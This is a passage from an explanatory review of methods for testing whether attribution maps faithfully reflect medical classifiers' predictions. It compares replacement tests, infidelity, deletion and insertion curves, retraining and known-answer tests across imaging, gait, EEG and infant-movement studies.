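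A low score cannot fall far, which probably explains part of this pattern. Correlations ignore the size of the drops, so they should be less affected, but noise from the choice of donor obscures small drops more easily. Suppose the average coefficient is 0.7 for detected cases and 0.1 for missed ones with both networks. With the detection rates above, the overall average would be 0.51 for the colour network and 0.21 for the other, even though their maps are equally good for each type of case.

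*Soft-CAM* (2025), which introduces self-explaining networks for medical images, evaluated faithfulness only on correctly classified samples. This is reasonable, but two networks may classify different patients correctly, so a comparison between models should use the patients that both classify correctly, ideally also matched on the original score. A comparison between attribution methods on one model only needs to use the same patients for every method.

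Restricting the sample to correctly classified patients also excludes those whose disease the model missed, and a clinician may most want an explanation in these cases. A study should report results for missed patients in a separate row rather than include them in the average. The more models a study compares, the fewer patients all of them classify correctly, and those who remain are likely to be the easiest cases.

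### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for the average coefficient should reflect how much the result would change with different patients. The bootstrap estimates this by resampling:

1. Draw as many patients as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the variables and recordings of each patient drawn.
3. Average the patients' coefficients.
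4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

Resampling the variables instead would be inappropriate, because the six gait curves aren't a random sample from a larger population of curves. A laboratory wants to know how well the maps will do for its next patient, who will have the same six. Resampling variables also works badly when there are few of them. If one draws four variables with replacement from four, about a third of the samples contain exactly two different variables. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the coefficient in these samples is 1 or −1 unless the two variables have equal attributions or equal drops.

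Recordings from the same person also need to stay together during resampling. Hutchinson and colleagues had 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people, about seven each. If the results for heartbeats from the same person had a correlation of 0.8, the 125 would contain about as much information as 21 independent ones. They therefore resampled people 5,000 times and kept all the heartbeats of each person drawn, which made the intervals for faithfulness considerably wider.

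To compare two attribution methods, one should compute the difference between their coefficients for each patient and resample those differences. Two methods can have overlapping intervals even if one does better for nearly every patient, because some patients are harder for both. With very few patients, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Hutchinson and colleagues had only seven at-risk people at the follow-up visit and describe their estimates of the networks' performance at that visit as imprecise. A study that small should show each patient's coefficient as well as the interval.

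## What have medical studies found with tests of this kind?

Clinical studies have used most parts of the test, but rarely together. Some have correlated attributions with prediction drops and others have replaced patient data with healthy data, but none of them has done both.

### Setting single voxels to zero

*An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification* comes closest to this test in its statistics. It explains a network that separates brain haemorrhages caused by tumours from other brain haemorrhages on CT scans. The researchers had scans from 349 patients, 144 of whom had tumours, and the network classified 80 percent correctly. They made attribution maps with seven methods, set each voxel to zero in turn, and correlated the attributions with the changes in the predicted probability.

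| Method | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.490 | 0.153 |
| Saliency | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Gradient SHAP | −0.092 | 0.258 |
| Gradient times input | −0.256 | 0.181 |

Saliency is the slope of the model's score with respect to each voxel, usually without its sign. SmoothGrad averages these slopes over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that treats positive and negative slopes separately.

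The researchers didn't include a random map, so it's hard to say how good 0.49 is. A random map with independent values would score about zero, but a map that marks the whole lesion evenly would be a tougher baseline. The preprocessing had already set everything outside the haemorrhage and the surrounding swelling to zero, so replacing a background voxel with zero changes nothing. Suppose the lesion covers 5 percent of the voxels, and the drops in the prediction inside it have a mean equal to their standard deviation. A map with 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside would then have a coefficient of 0.70, although it doesn't show which parts of the lesion matter. If the correlation included the background, much of Grad-CAM++'s score could have come from the contrast between lesion and background. Its average attribution was 0.639 in the haemorrhage, 0.435 in the swelling and 0.014 in the background.

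The result for gradient times input is strange, because its coefficient should have been close to 1. Each image had 800,000 voxels (200 × 200 × 20), and setting one of them to zero is such a small change that the slope times the voxel's value should predict the drop almost exactly. Rounding errors could pull the coefficient towards zero but not this far below it. Perhaps the maps and the recorded changes didn't refer to quite the same quantity. For example, if the test recorded the size of each change without its direction, it would favour maps without negative values, such as those from Grad-CAM++ and saliency. This is speculation, but it would be sensible for a laboratory that got such a result to check its signs before ranking the methods.

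The researchers then used the Grad-CAM++ maps to compare regions. They had expected the swelling to be especially important, because its volume had helped to identify tumours in earlier work. Instead, the haemorrhage had the higher average attribution in both groups. A correlation over single voxels is weak support for the conclusion that the haemorrhage mattered more to the model. Replacing the whole swelling, and then the whole haemorrhage, would have tested this more directly. The replacement values couldn't have been healthy in the usual sense, since every patient had a haemorrhage, but they could have come from patients without tumours.

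### Values from other patients

*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) took its replacement values from real patients. The model predicts whether a woman will develop arm swelling (lymphoedema) after radiotherapy for breast cancer. It uses 79 attributes, such as body mass index and the number of lymph nodes removed, and 207 if-then rules extracted from an ensemble of neural networks. A patient's data can match several rules, and the weighted votes of the matching rules determine the prediction.

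The team compared four ways of ranking the attributes for 3,670 patients: SHAP, LIME, a count of how often each attribute appears in the rules that the patient's data match, and a weighted version of that count, which the team proposed. They then replaced each patient's values with those of ten other patients from the cohort, one donor at a time. In one test, they replaced the highest-ranked attribute, then the two highest, and so on up to ten, and averaged the drops in the predicted class's score. In the other, they measured the effect of replacing each attribute on its own and computed Spearman's coefficient between these effects and the attributions.

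| Ranking | Average drop, top ten | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 0.336 |
| Rule count | 0.299 | 0.169 |
| Weighted rule count | 0.259 | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.225 | 0.251 |
| Random order | 0.039 | – |

All four rankings beat the random order by a wide margin, which is the clearest result of this kind in a medical study. The correlations are much less impressive, which Umbrico and colleagues attribute partly to redundancy among the rules.

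LIME came last in the first test but took second place in the other. The average drop depends only on the top ten attributes, whereas the correlation covers all 79. The rule counts also leave out every attribute that doesn't appear in a matched rule, but replacing such an attribute can change the prediction by making the data match a new rule. LIME and SHAP can detect this effect because they use the model's output for altered data.

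The donors were a random sample of the cohort, not women at low risk. The test also tracked the score of the class the model had predicted, which was "low risk" for 72 percent of the patients. For these women, a drop in the score means that another patient's values raised the predicted risk. This is the reverse of replacing a sick patient's data with healthy data, and an average over all patients mixes the two. A laboratory could use the same data to get closer to a test of healthy replacement by testing only the high-risk patients and using only low-risk donors.

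Replacing single attributes also creates impossible patients. Each category is a separate yes-or-no attribute, so replacing one could make a woman both premenopausal and postmenopausal. The team had already grouped the 79 attributes into 29 clinical factors, such as menopausal status, to make the explanations easier to read. Replacing whole factors would have avoided many of these contradictions.

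SHAP values in this study also depended on the reference sample. The team computed them five times, each with a different random set of 30 patients as the reference. Rankings from pairs of these sets had an average Spearman's coefficient of only 0.592. The team averaged the five versions before the test, but someone using a single set of 30 could get a noticeably different explanation for the same patient.

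### Moving infants' joints

Researchers in Norway have tested attribution maps for a model that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The model, an ensemble of 70 neural networks, tracks 19 points on the infant's body and uses their positions and velocities and the distances between them. The data come from 557 infants with medical risk factors, and a paediatrician later determined which infants had cerebral palsy.

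Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, compared Grad-CAM with its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the network's final weights instead of slopes. They used 160 five-second clips from correctly classified videos, including 24 clips from infants with cerebral palsy. They shifted the joints that the map ranked as most important by 1 percent of the infant's height in a random direction and measured the change in predicted risk. They repeated this with every number of joints from 1 to 19 and took the area under the resulting curve, then did the same for the joints ranked as unimportant.

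| | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from important joints (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| Change from unimportant joints (lower is better) | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |

Both methods beat the random map, but the advantage for important joints is small. An area of 0.78 over 19 set sizes corresponds to an average change in risk of about 0.04, and the gap to the random map is less than half a percentage point. The gap is small partly because all maps must give the same result once the set includes every joint. For one of the ten network designs in the ensemble, the random map did better on important joints than either method, scoring 0.762, against 0.680 for CAM and 0.621 for Grad-CAM.

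Such small shifts keep the body realistic but may be too small to test much. Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, had tried a similar test on a network that recognises everyday actions. For writing, the action the network recognised worst, random maps scored better on important joints than CAM and Grad-CAM at every shift from 2.5 to 40 centimetres. The network's output hardly changed even with large shifts. They concluded that the test was unreliable for this network.

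The infant study's shifts were also limited because they moved each joint by the same amount in every frame, which changed its position but not its velocity. But velocities proved important in the follow-up study, *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made the joints move faster or slower, and also widened or narrowed their changes of angle, while keeping the bones the same length. They took each joint's typical range of speed from the 5th and 95th percentiles in the training data, then went up to five times beyond it.

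They first determined which joints the maps highlighted most often, separately for clips with very high and very low predicted risk. They then changed either those joints or all the others in 493 clips of each kind. The table shows the median predicted risk after the speed changes that had the largest effects.

| Clips and method | Original risk | Important joints changed | Other joints changed |
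|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, CAM, faster | 0.89 | Little change | 0.15 |
| High risk, Grad-CAM, faster | 0.89 | Little change | Below 0.20 |
| Low risk, CAM, slower | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Low risk, Grad-CAM, slower | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The joints highlighted as important had the larger effect in only one of the four comparisons. In the high-risk clips, both methods highlighted the head, and Grad-CAM also highlighted the neck and shoulders. Speeding up the movement of these parts barely affected the prediction, but speeding up the rest of the body made the model classify most high-risk infants as healthy.

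This comparison doesn't show that the maps for high-risk infants were wrong, because the "other" joints included both arms and both legs, and replacing them changed much more of the body than replacing the important joints did. A random set of joints the same size as the important set would have been a better control. It's also possible that the model uses the head's position instead of its speed, which would fit the earlier result with shifted joints. Pellano and colleagues leave open whether their changes missed what matters about the head or the model depends mostly on the limbs.

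The ranges also came from clips in the same risk group, not from healthy infants, so speeding up a high-risk infant's legs to several times the group's range may produce movements that no healthy infant makes. The researchers could have used the low-risk clips as donors if they had found a way to line up spontaneous movements, which have no shared cycle like a stride.

In *Choose Your Explanation*, Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024) tested SHAP and Grad-CAM on the same infants by changing the weights of joints inside the network instead of changing the recordings. Performance fell faster when they changed the joints that SHAP ranked highest than when they chose joints at random. The same was true for Grad-CAM when they computed it from a late convolutional layer, but not from the attention layer that follows, which assigns importance to moments in time and treats all joints alike. The two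 versions of Grad-CAM had a Spearman correlation of −0.13, so a study that reports a result for "Grad-CAM" needs to name the layer.

### Filling in healthy tissue

Two studies of mammograms come closest to replacing a patient's data with healthy data. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020), the researchers trained a network to fill gaps in an image with healthy-looking breast tissue. When they used it to replace the masses in patients' mammograms, a classifier's AUROC for separating patients from healthy women fell from 0.89 to 0.83. As a control, they replaced parts of healthy women's mammograms, and the AUROC was 0.88. The follow-up, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020), reported a smaller effect, with an AUROC of 0.86 after replacing diseased tissue and 0.89 after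 replacing healthy tissue.

The control shows that the filling itself hardly disturbed the classifier. A healthy-to-healthy swap provides the same check for gait curves. But the classifier still did surprisingly well without the masses. If they had been its only evidence and the filling had removed them perfectly, its AUROC would have been near 0.5, which is the level of guessing. It probably used other signs in the breast as well, or the filling left traces of the masses.

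The AUROC is also a crude measure of the drops. It depends only on how patients rank against healthy women, so all the patients' scores could fall a long way without changing the AUROC, as long as they stayed above the healthy women's scores. The drop for each patient would have been more informative, and the researchers could have correlated it with the attributions in the replaced region. Instead, they compared their own maps with saliency and Grad-CAM mainly by how small and focused the highlighted areas were. Smaller areas make a map easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful.

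*Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (2024) describes a similar method for recordings with several channels. It compares a classifier's output under a patient's disease state with its output under a baseline state, typically that of healthy controls, and can do this one channel at a time. The result is close to the prediction drop in a replacement test, but the method uses it as the attribution map itself, so, as with occlusion, there is no separate map to test.

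Geiger and colleagues did use healthy averages to test separate maps, but they didn't correlate the attributions with the drops.

### Neutral values in breast MRI and EEG

Most other medical studies replace data with values meant to be neutral. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the results depend on the choice of values. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and tested seven attribution methods on 116 scans. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. Besides Grad-CAM, the best method was gradient attention rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients.

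| Replacement | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Patch hidden inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the two best methods were hardly better than a random order. When the researchers hid patches from the network's attention, so that it processed the scan without them, both methods did much better than random. The two methods' own scores were similar in both tests. The random order's score changed, because black patches were far darker than anything in the real scans and ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. Researchers who used only black patches and left out the random order would have reported much the same scores for these two methods without noticing that the test couldn't be used to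 tell good maps from bad ones.

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score for hidden patches then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. A map averaged over classes can therefore be a poor guide to what lowers the model's score for one diagnosis.

The network classified only 57 percent of the scans correctly. The researchers rightly point out that a map should reflect even a poor model's reasoning, but a model's confidence has less room to fall when it is already low. Hutchinson and colleagues showed in their ECG study how easily a difference in detection can be mistaken for a difference in faithfulness.

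For EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, the natural variable is a whole channel. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) replaced channels with an average of the recording's signal over time. It averaged the maps of all recordings to get one ranking of channels for the whole test set. With gradient times input, this ranking was only marginally better than a random order, which the paper took as support for using LRP instead. But a single ranking for everyone can't show whether a map is accurate for a particular person. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a test for models that detect depression and abnormal EEGs. It also replaces whole channels with averages, and it includes Spearman's coefficient between attributions and effects. An average channel is nearly flat, so it isn't a healthy replacement.

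### How the results compare

The table lists the parts of the test that the main studies share.

| Study | Replacement values | Unit replaced | Highest mean correlation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification* | Zeros | Voxel | 0.49 | No random map |
| Umbrico and colleagues | Other patients | Attribute | 0.34 | Far better than random |
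| Pellano and colleagues, shifted joints | Small random shifts | Joint | None | Slightly better than random |
| Pellano and colleagues, changed speeds | Scaled movements | Group of joints | None | Better than other joints in one of four cases |
| *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* | Generated healthy tissue | Whole mass | None | Larger effect than in healthy tissue |
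| Poolpol and colleagues | Constants or hidden patches | Patch | None | Depends on the replacement |

No attribution method did best in every study. Grad-CAM did well on breast MRI and slightly better than random on the infant data, but it scored only 0.116 on the CT scans, where the closely related Grad-CAM++ came first. SHAP came first in the radiotherapy study, unsurprisingly, because it also replaces a patient's values with those of other patients. Gradient times input did badly in both studies that tested it, though the CT result is suspicious and the EEG result is for a single ranking shared by all recordings.

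The two highest correlations, 0.49 and 0.34, are moderate at best. They aren't comparable with each other, because one covers hundreds of thousands of voxels, probably with a large background, and the other covers 79 attributes, many of which don't affect the prediction for a given patient. Neither study measured how high the correlation could have been. The radiotherapy team could have estimated this from how well the single-attribute effects agreed between two groups of donors.

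Random maps did worse than attribution maps in most of the studies that included them, so attribution maps usually contain some information about the model. The advantage ranges from almost nothing to nearly tenfold and depends at least as much on the replacement as on the attribution method. In Han and Kim's echocardiography study, the effect of replacing the ventricle also varied widely between networks.

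None of these studies combines healthy reference values, whole variables and a correlation, and gait research seems to have no published example either. Xiang and colleagues reviewed gait studies and found that LRP was the most common method for explaining neural networks, used in seven studies, so there are plenty of maps to test. Slijepcevic and colleagues' recordings could provide the data. Replacing each patient's six curves, one at a time, with those of every healthy control would take about 49,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the 800,000 needed to replace every voxel in a single CT scan.

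## Do other tests of faithfulness reach the same verdict?

Most of the medical studies above changed the parts of the input that a map ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell, instead of computing a correlation. Researchers treat this as a test of faithfulness too, along with several others, but a map that does well on one test can do badly on another.

### Does the map predict the size of the drop?

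Infidelity, Yeh and colleagues' squared-error measure, has this formula:

infidelity = average over *I* of [ Σ φᵢ*I*ᵢ − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Here *I* is the change subtracted from the patient's data *x*, *s* is the score, and φᵢ is the map's estimate of the effect per unit of change in input value *i*. The sum is the drop the map predicts, and the term in round brackets is the actual drop. A perfect map has an infidelity of 0. If a map's values already include the size of the change, as those of integrated gradients do, the predicted drop is the sum of the attributions of the replaced values.

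In the worked example, replacing one variable at a time lowered the logit by 3, 1, 2 and 0. The table compares these drops with three maps.

| Map | Knee | Hip | Ankle | Pelvis | Pearson's coefficient | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Doubled | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| Same value everywhere | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Undefined | 1.25 |

Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation at 1.00 but raises infidelity from 0 to 3.5, which is worse than for a map that doesn't distinguish the variables. The doubling makes no difference to a clinician who only wants to know which joint mattered most, but it would badly mislead one who reads the 6 as the expected fall in the log-odds. Like repeated-measures correlation, infidelity unfairly penalizes rescaled Grad-CAM maps unless the tester first finds the best-fitting scale.

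The result also depends on the kind of change. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) measured infidelity with small random noise, on models that classify skin lesions and models that predict loan repayment. Small changes show how the score behaves near the patient's data, which can differ from the effect of a full replacement even in a linear model. Suppose the score is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the patient's values exceed the healthy reference by 0.1 in *x*₁ and by 2 in *x*₂. Replacing *x*₁ lowers the score by 0.3 and replacing *x*₂ lowers it by 2, so *x*₂ ranks first. But if both values change by the same small amount, *x*₁ has three times the effect of *x*₂, as the gradient correctly shows.

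Iselborn and colleagues found that the plain gradient scored about as low as random maps on a test that removes features in order, even for linear models. When they adjusted the test to account for the direction of each change, the gradient came first for the linear models, and an approximation of Shapley values often did worse than random on the loan data. They also found the infidelity metric noisy, because it relies on random samples. They used 640 altered copies of each skin image, and think it is difficult to tell attribution methods apart without large numbers of copies.

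### Removing the top variables or keeping only those

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures in 2020 for language models whose explanations pick out a few words. Let *R* be the set of variables that a map ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

The score is usually a probability. A faithful map has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on *R*, and low sufficiency, because *R* is enough to keep the score high.

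In the worked example, the top two variables are the knee and the ankle. Replacing both with healthy data lowers the logit from 4 to −1 and the probability from 0.982 to 0.269, so comprehensiveness is 0.713. Keeping these two and replacing the rest lowers the probability only to 0.953, so sufficiency is 0.029. The map does well on both measures.

The measures can conflict when variables are redundant. In the earlier model where one stiff knee raises the score as much as two, the patient's score is 1.4. If *R* can hold only one variable, the ankle is the better choice by comprehensiveness, because replacing it lowers the score by 0.4 while replacing one knee changes nothing. A knee is the better choice by sufficiency, because one stiff knee in an otherwise healthy recording gives a score of 1.0, while the ankle alone gives 0.4.

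Deletion curves extend comprehensiveness to every set size by removing the variables in order of importance, and insertion curves extend sufficiency by adding them to the reference in the same order. Attributions score well if the area under the deletion curve is small and the area under the insertion curve is large. Both curves use only the order of the attributions, so they would give the same result whether the knee's attribution were 3 or 300.

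Insertion and deletion tests can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested many methods on two image datasets with two networks each. Integrated gradients had the worst insertion result in all four comparisons, but the best or second-best deletion result. With the network VGG16 on ImageNet, its area under the curve was 0.098 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.039 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.453 and 0.102 for Grad-CAM. This is probably because integrated gradients marks scattered pixels. Removing such pixels can ruin a picture, but adding them to a blank one doesn't produce a recognisable object.

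Zhang and McMillan also built a method that directly optimises the insertion curve. Its maps had the best insertion results, at 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50. They then switched off the internal features that had supported each original prediction. The optimised maps kept about 80 percent of their insertion result, whereas the other methods in the main comparison kept between 36 and 46 percent. The optimised maps had evidently highlighted pixels that produced the right answer through features the network hadn't used for the full picture. A healthy replacement test is open to the same objection because it also measures only the output.

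### Retraining the model or building it by hand

ROAR, which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. This avoids strange inputs because the new model was trained on data altered in the same way.

But the result describes the retrained model rather than the original. If the original gait classifier relied on the left knee alone, a retrained one could use the right knee and lose no accuracy, making a perfectly faithful map look wrong. The retrained model can also learn the diagnosis from which curve is missing, if the maps mostly highlight the hip in patients with hip disease and the knee in patients with knee disease.

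Known-answer tests use a model for which the correct map is known in advance. Synthetic data alone aren't enough, because a trained network may not use all the informative features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects at the centre and the edge, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counts the pixels of several colours and picks the most common colour. Every pixel of these colours contributes equally, so the correct map is known.

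Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed this test with a black reference and passed with the images' true background, which was a very dark grey. A black reference differs from the background, so background pixels can wrongly receive attributions. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them attributions with the wrong sign.

A failure on such a simple network is a good reason to distrust a method or its settings. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work on a trained gait classifier, which is far less orderly than a network that counts colours.

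### Different claims or unreliable tests?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Replacing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives their results for three maps, with *R* as the top two features, and adds Pearson's coefficient over the four single replacements.

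| Map | Pearson's coefficient | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | −0.10 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | −0.36 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each of the three criteria. The map that perfectly matches the drops in score from replacing one feature at a time comes last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its top feature has a large effect when the other three are present, but its top two features on their own give a score of only 1. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially odd.

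Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims. An attribution map is a list of numbers, and people can read it as a prediction of how far the score will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that matter. Faithfulness requires the chosen reading to be accurate but doesn't determine which reading to choose. All the criteria in their analysis compare the model's scores for original and altered inputs, so the criteria share a standard of accuracy. They differ in the quantity they define, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree. The right criterion depends on what the map is for.

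In 2020, Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychometrics to tests of attribution maps and found that the tests did not measure the same thing. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the results, the method that ranked first on one test often ranked last on another, and some tests depended strongly on settings in ways their inventors hadn't documented. Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some of these tests aren't reliable enough for real use.

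Later comparisons also find limited agreement. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) divided each image's pixels into groups by attribution and replaced one group at a time. This is closer to replacing single gait curves than a deletion curve is. Each pair of groups raised the map's score if the group with the higher attributions caused the larger drop in the model's prediction, and lowered it otherwise. Pairs whose attributions differed more had more weight. These scores had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with four tests that remove pixels cumulatively. Those four tests had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other, though they alter images in much the same way and so may share errors.

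In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, a test based on Sensitivity-*n* had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness measures, and infidelity had none. Infidelity also did not distinguish the attribution methods from each other, so its lack of correlation is more likely due to noise than to its testing a different claim. Infidelity agreed more with the test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns each explanation into a predictor and tests it on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, that test's rankings of four methods had an average correlation of 0.433 with the rankings from infidelity and 0.452 with those from faithfulness correlation.

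Shanklin and colleagues' proof shows that tests can disagree without any measurement error, so low agreement alone doesn't show that a test is faulty. But the proof doesn't show that most disagreement in practice arises this way. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network provides evidence of actual measurement error. They made a second version that reacts unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle. These colours never occur in ordinary images, so the correct map stays the same. They then ranked attribution methods by three tests and by agreement with the correct map, and computed Spearman's coefficient between the rankings.

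| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate, and insertion became useless, even though the network handled ordinary images as before. A difference in claims can't explain that loss, though it could explain part of the gap that remains in the first row. Sensitivity-*n*, which compares the sums of attributions with the changes in output, did best in both versions. This is mildly encouraging for the healthy replacement test, which makes the same comparison.

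Picard and colleagues found that the choice of reference strongly affects rankings. As Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge, results from different references can disagree either because they measure different things or because the test is unreliable. Replacing a patient's data with zeros tests something different from replacing it with a healthy curve, but curves from two healthy donors of the same age and build should test the same thing, so a disagreement between them is closer to measurement error. A laboratory can tell which problem it has by repeating each test with new draws of similar donors. A test whose verdict changes with each draw is unreliable, while two tests that each give stable results but disagree with each other are probably measuring different things.

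### A large study of deletion tests on time series

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, examined how much deletion tests depend on the replacement values. They used two datasets of engine noise, two of fetal ECGs and one from semiconductor manufacturing. For each dataset, they tested eleven attribution methods and a random map on 25 trained networks, five of each of five designs. They divided each recording into stretches of 2.5 or 10 percent of its length and ranked the stretches by mean attribution. They then replaced the stretches with 23 kinds of values, none taken from another recording, such as zeros, noise, smoothed data and copies of neighbouring stretches.

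They object to removing only the most important stretches. With an unsuitable replacement, the predicted class's probability can fall from 1 to 0 after one or two steps, whichever stretches one replaces, and this looks like an excellent map. They therefore also removed the least important stretches first and computed two scores. The Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) measures the gap between the two curves, like Baer and colleagues' degradation score, but gives early steps more weight:

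DDS = Σ (*L*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) · ((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³

*M*ᵢ is the probability after *i* steps when the most important stretches go first, *L*ᵢ is the probability when the least important go first, and *n* is the number of steps. Dividing the sum by its largest possible value puts it between −1 and 1. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

The Perturbation Effect Size (PES) measures consistency as the share of recordings with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. A combined index is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of DDS and PES, or zero if their signs conflict. For example, a DDS of 0.3 and a PES of 0.9 give an index of 0.45. Scores of −0.3 and −0.9 give the same index, although the map consistently ranks the stretches backwards. Šimić and colleagues accept this because one can correct a reversed map, but anyone who uses the index needs to check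 the signs too.

No replacement worked best in every case. Zeros, the recording's mean and a filter that keeps only abrupt changes did well on average, while smoothing did badly. On one ECG dataset, copying the preceding stretch of the recording worked best for ResNet, with an index of 0.81, and zeros worked best for Inception, with 0.72, though the two networks were about equally accurate. The best replacement also differed between classes. Šimić and colleagues infer that the best replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data, so a generator trained only on the data may supply poor replacements. They didn't test such a generator, but the same concern applies to generated healthy curves.

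Occlusion came first overall among the attribution methods. Grad-CAM did about as well on the convolutional networks, and integrated gradients followed. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling approximation of Shapley values, did worst apart from the random map. Occlusion did well partly because it measures almost the same thing as the first step of a deletion test. The ranking didn't carry over reliably to new data. Gradient times input came first when the team tried the procedure on wrist movements recorded while healthy people imitated epileptic seizures, walked, ran or sawed.

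Their final ranking averages the results across replacements, giving a replacement more weight if at least one method scored highly with it. In their example, a replacement with a top index of 0.451 gets about 84 times the weight of one with 0.049. This reduces the influence of bad replacements, but it assumes that a large gap between the curves means a good replacement. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if the knee were healthy needs healthy curves as its replacement, and it shouldn't switch to zeros just because they give a higher index.

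### Matching the test to the use

| Use of the map | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Ranking joints by how far the score would fall if each were healthy | Faithfulness correlation with healthy donors |
| Reading each value as an expected fall in the log-odds | Infidelity with the same replacements |
| Naming a few variables on which the diagnosis depended | Comprehensiveness or a deletion curve |
| Showing a few curves that support the diagnosis by themselves | Sufficiency or an insertion curve |
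| Seeing how small measurement errors would affect the score | Infidelity with small noise |
| Deciding which measurements a future model needs | Retraining |
| Checking a method or its software before using it on patients | A known-answer test |

Rules about what an explanation must contain can narrow the choice of test. US lenders, for example, don't have to say how much each reason for refusing a loan counted, so infidelity would penalise errors in numbers that the applicant never receives. But if a hospital report prints a percentage beside each joint, the size of each percentage matters, and a correlation can't test whether it is right.

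*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, points out that these scores are usually only a rough guide to which method is better, because the true attributions are unknown. With six gait curves, computing several of the scores takes little computation. The 64 runs that cover every combination of patient and healthy curves also supply all the model outputs needed for infidelity with those replacements, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and both kinds of curve. A laboratory can specify in advance the test that fits its use, then report the others beside it, including any that disagree.
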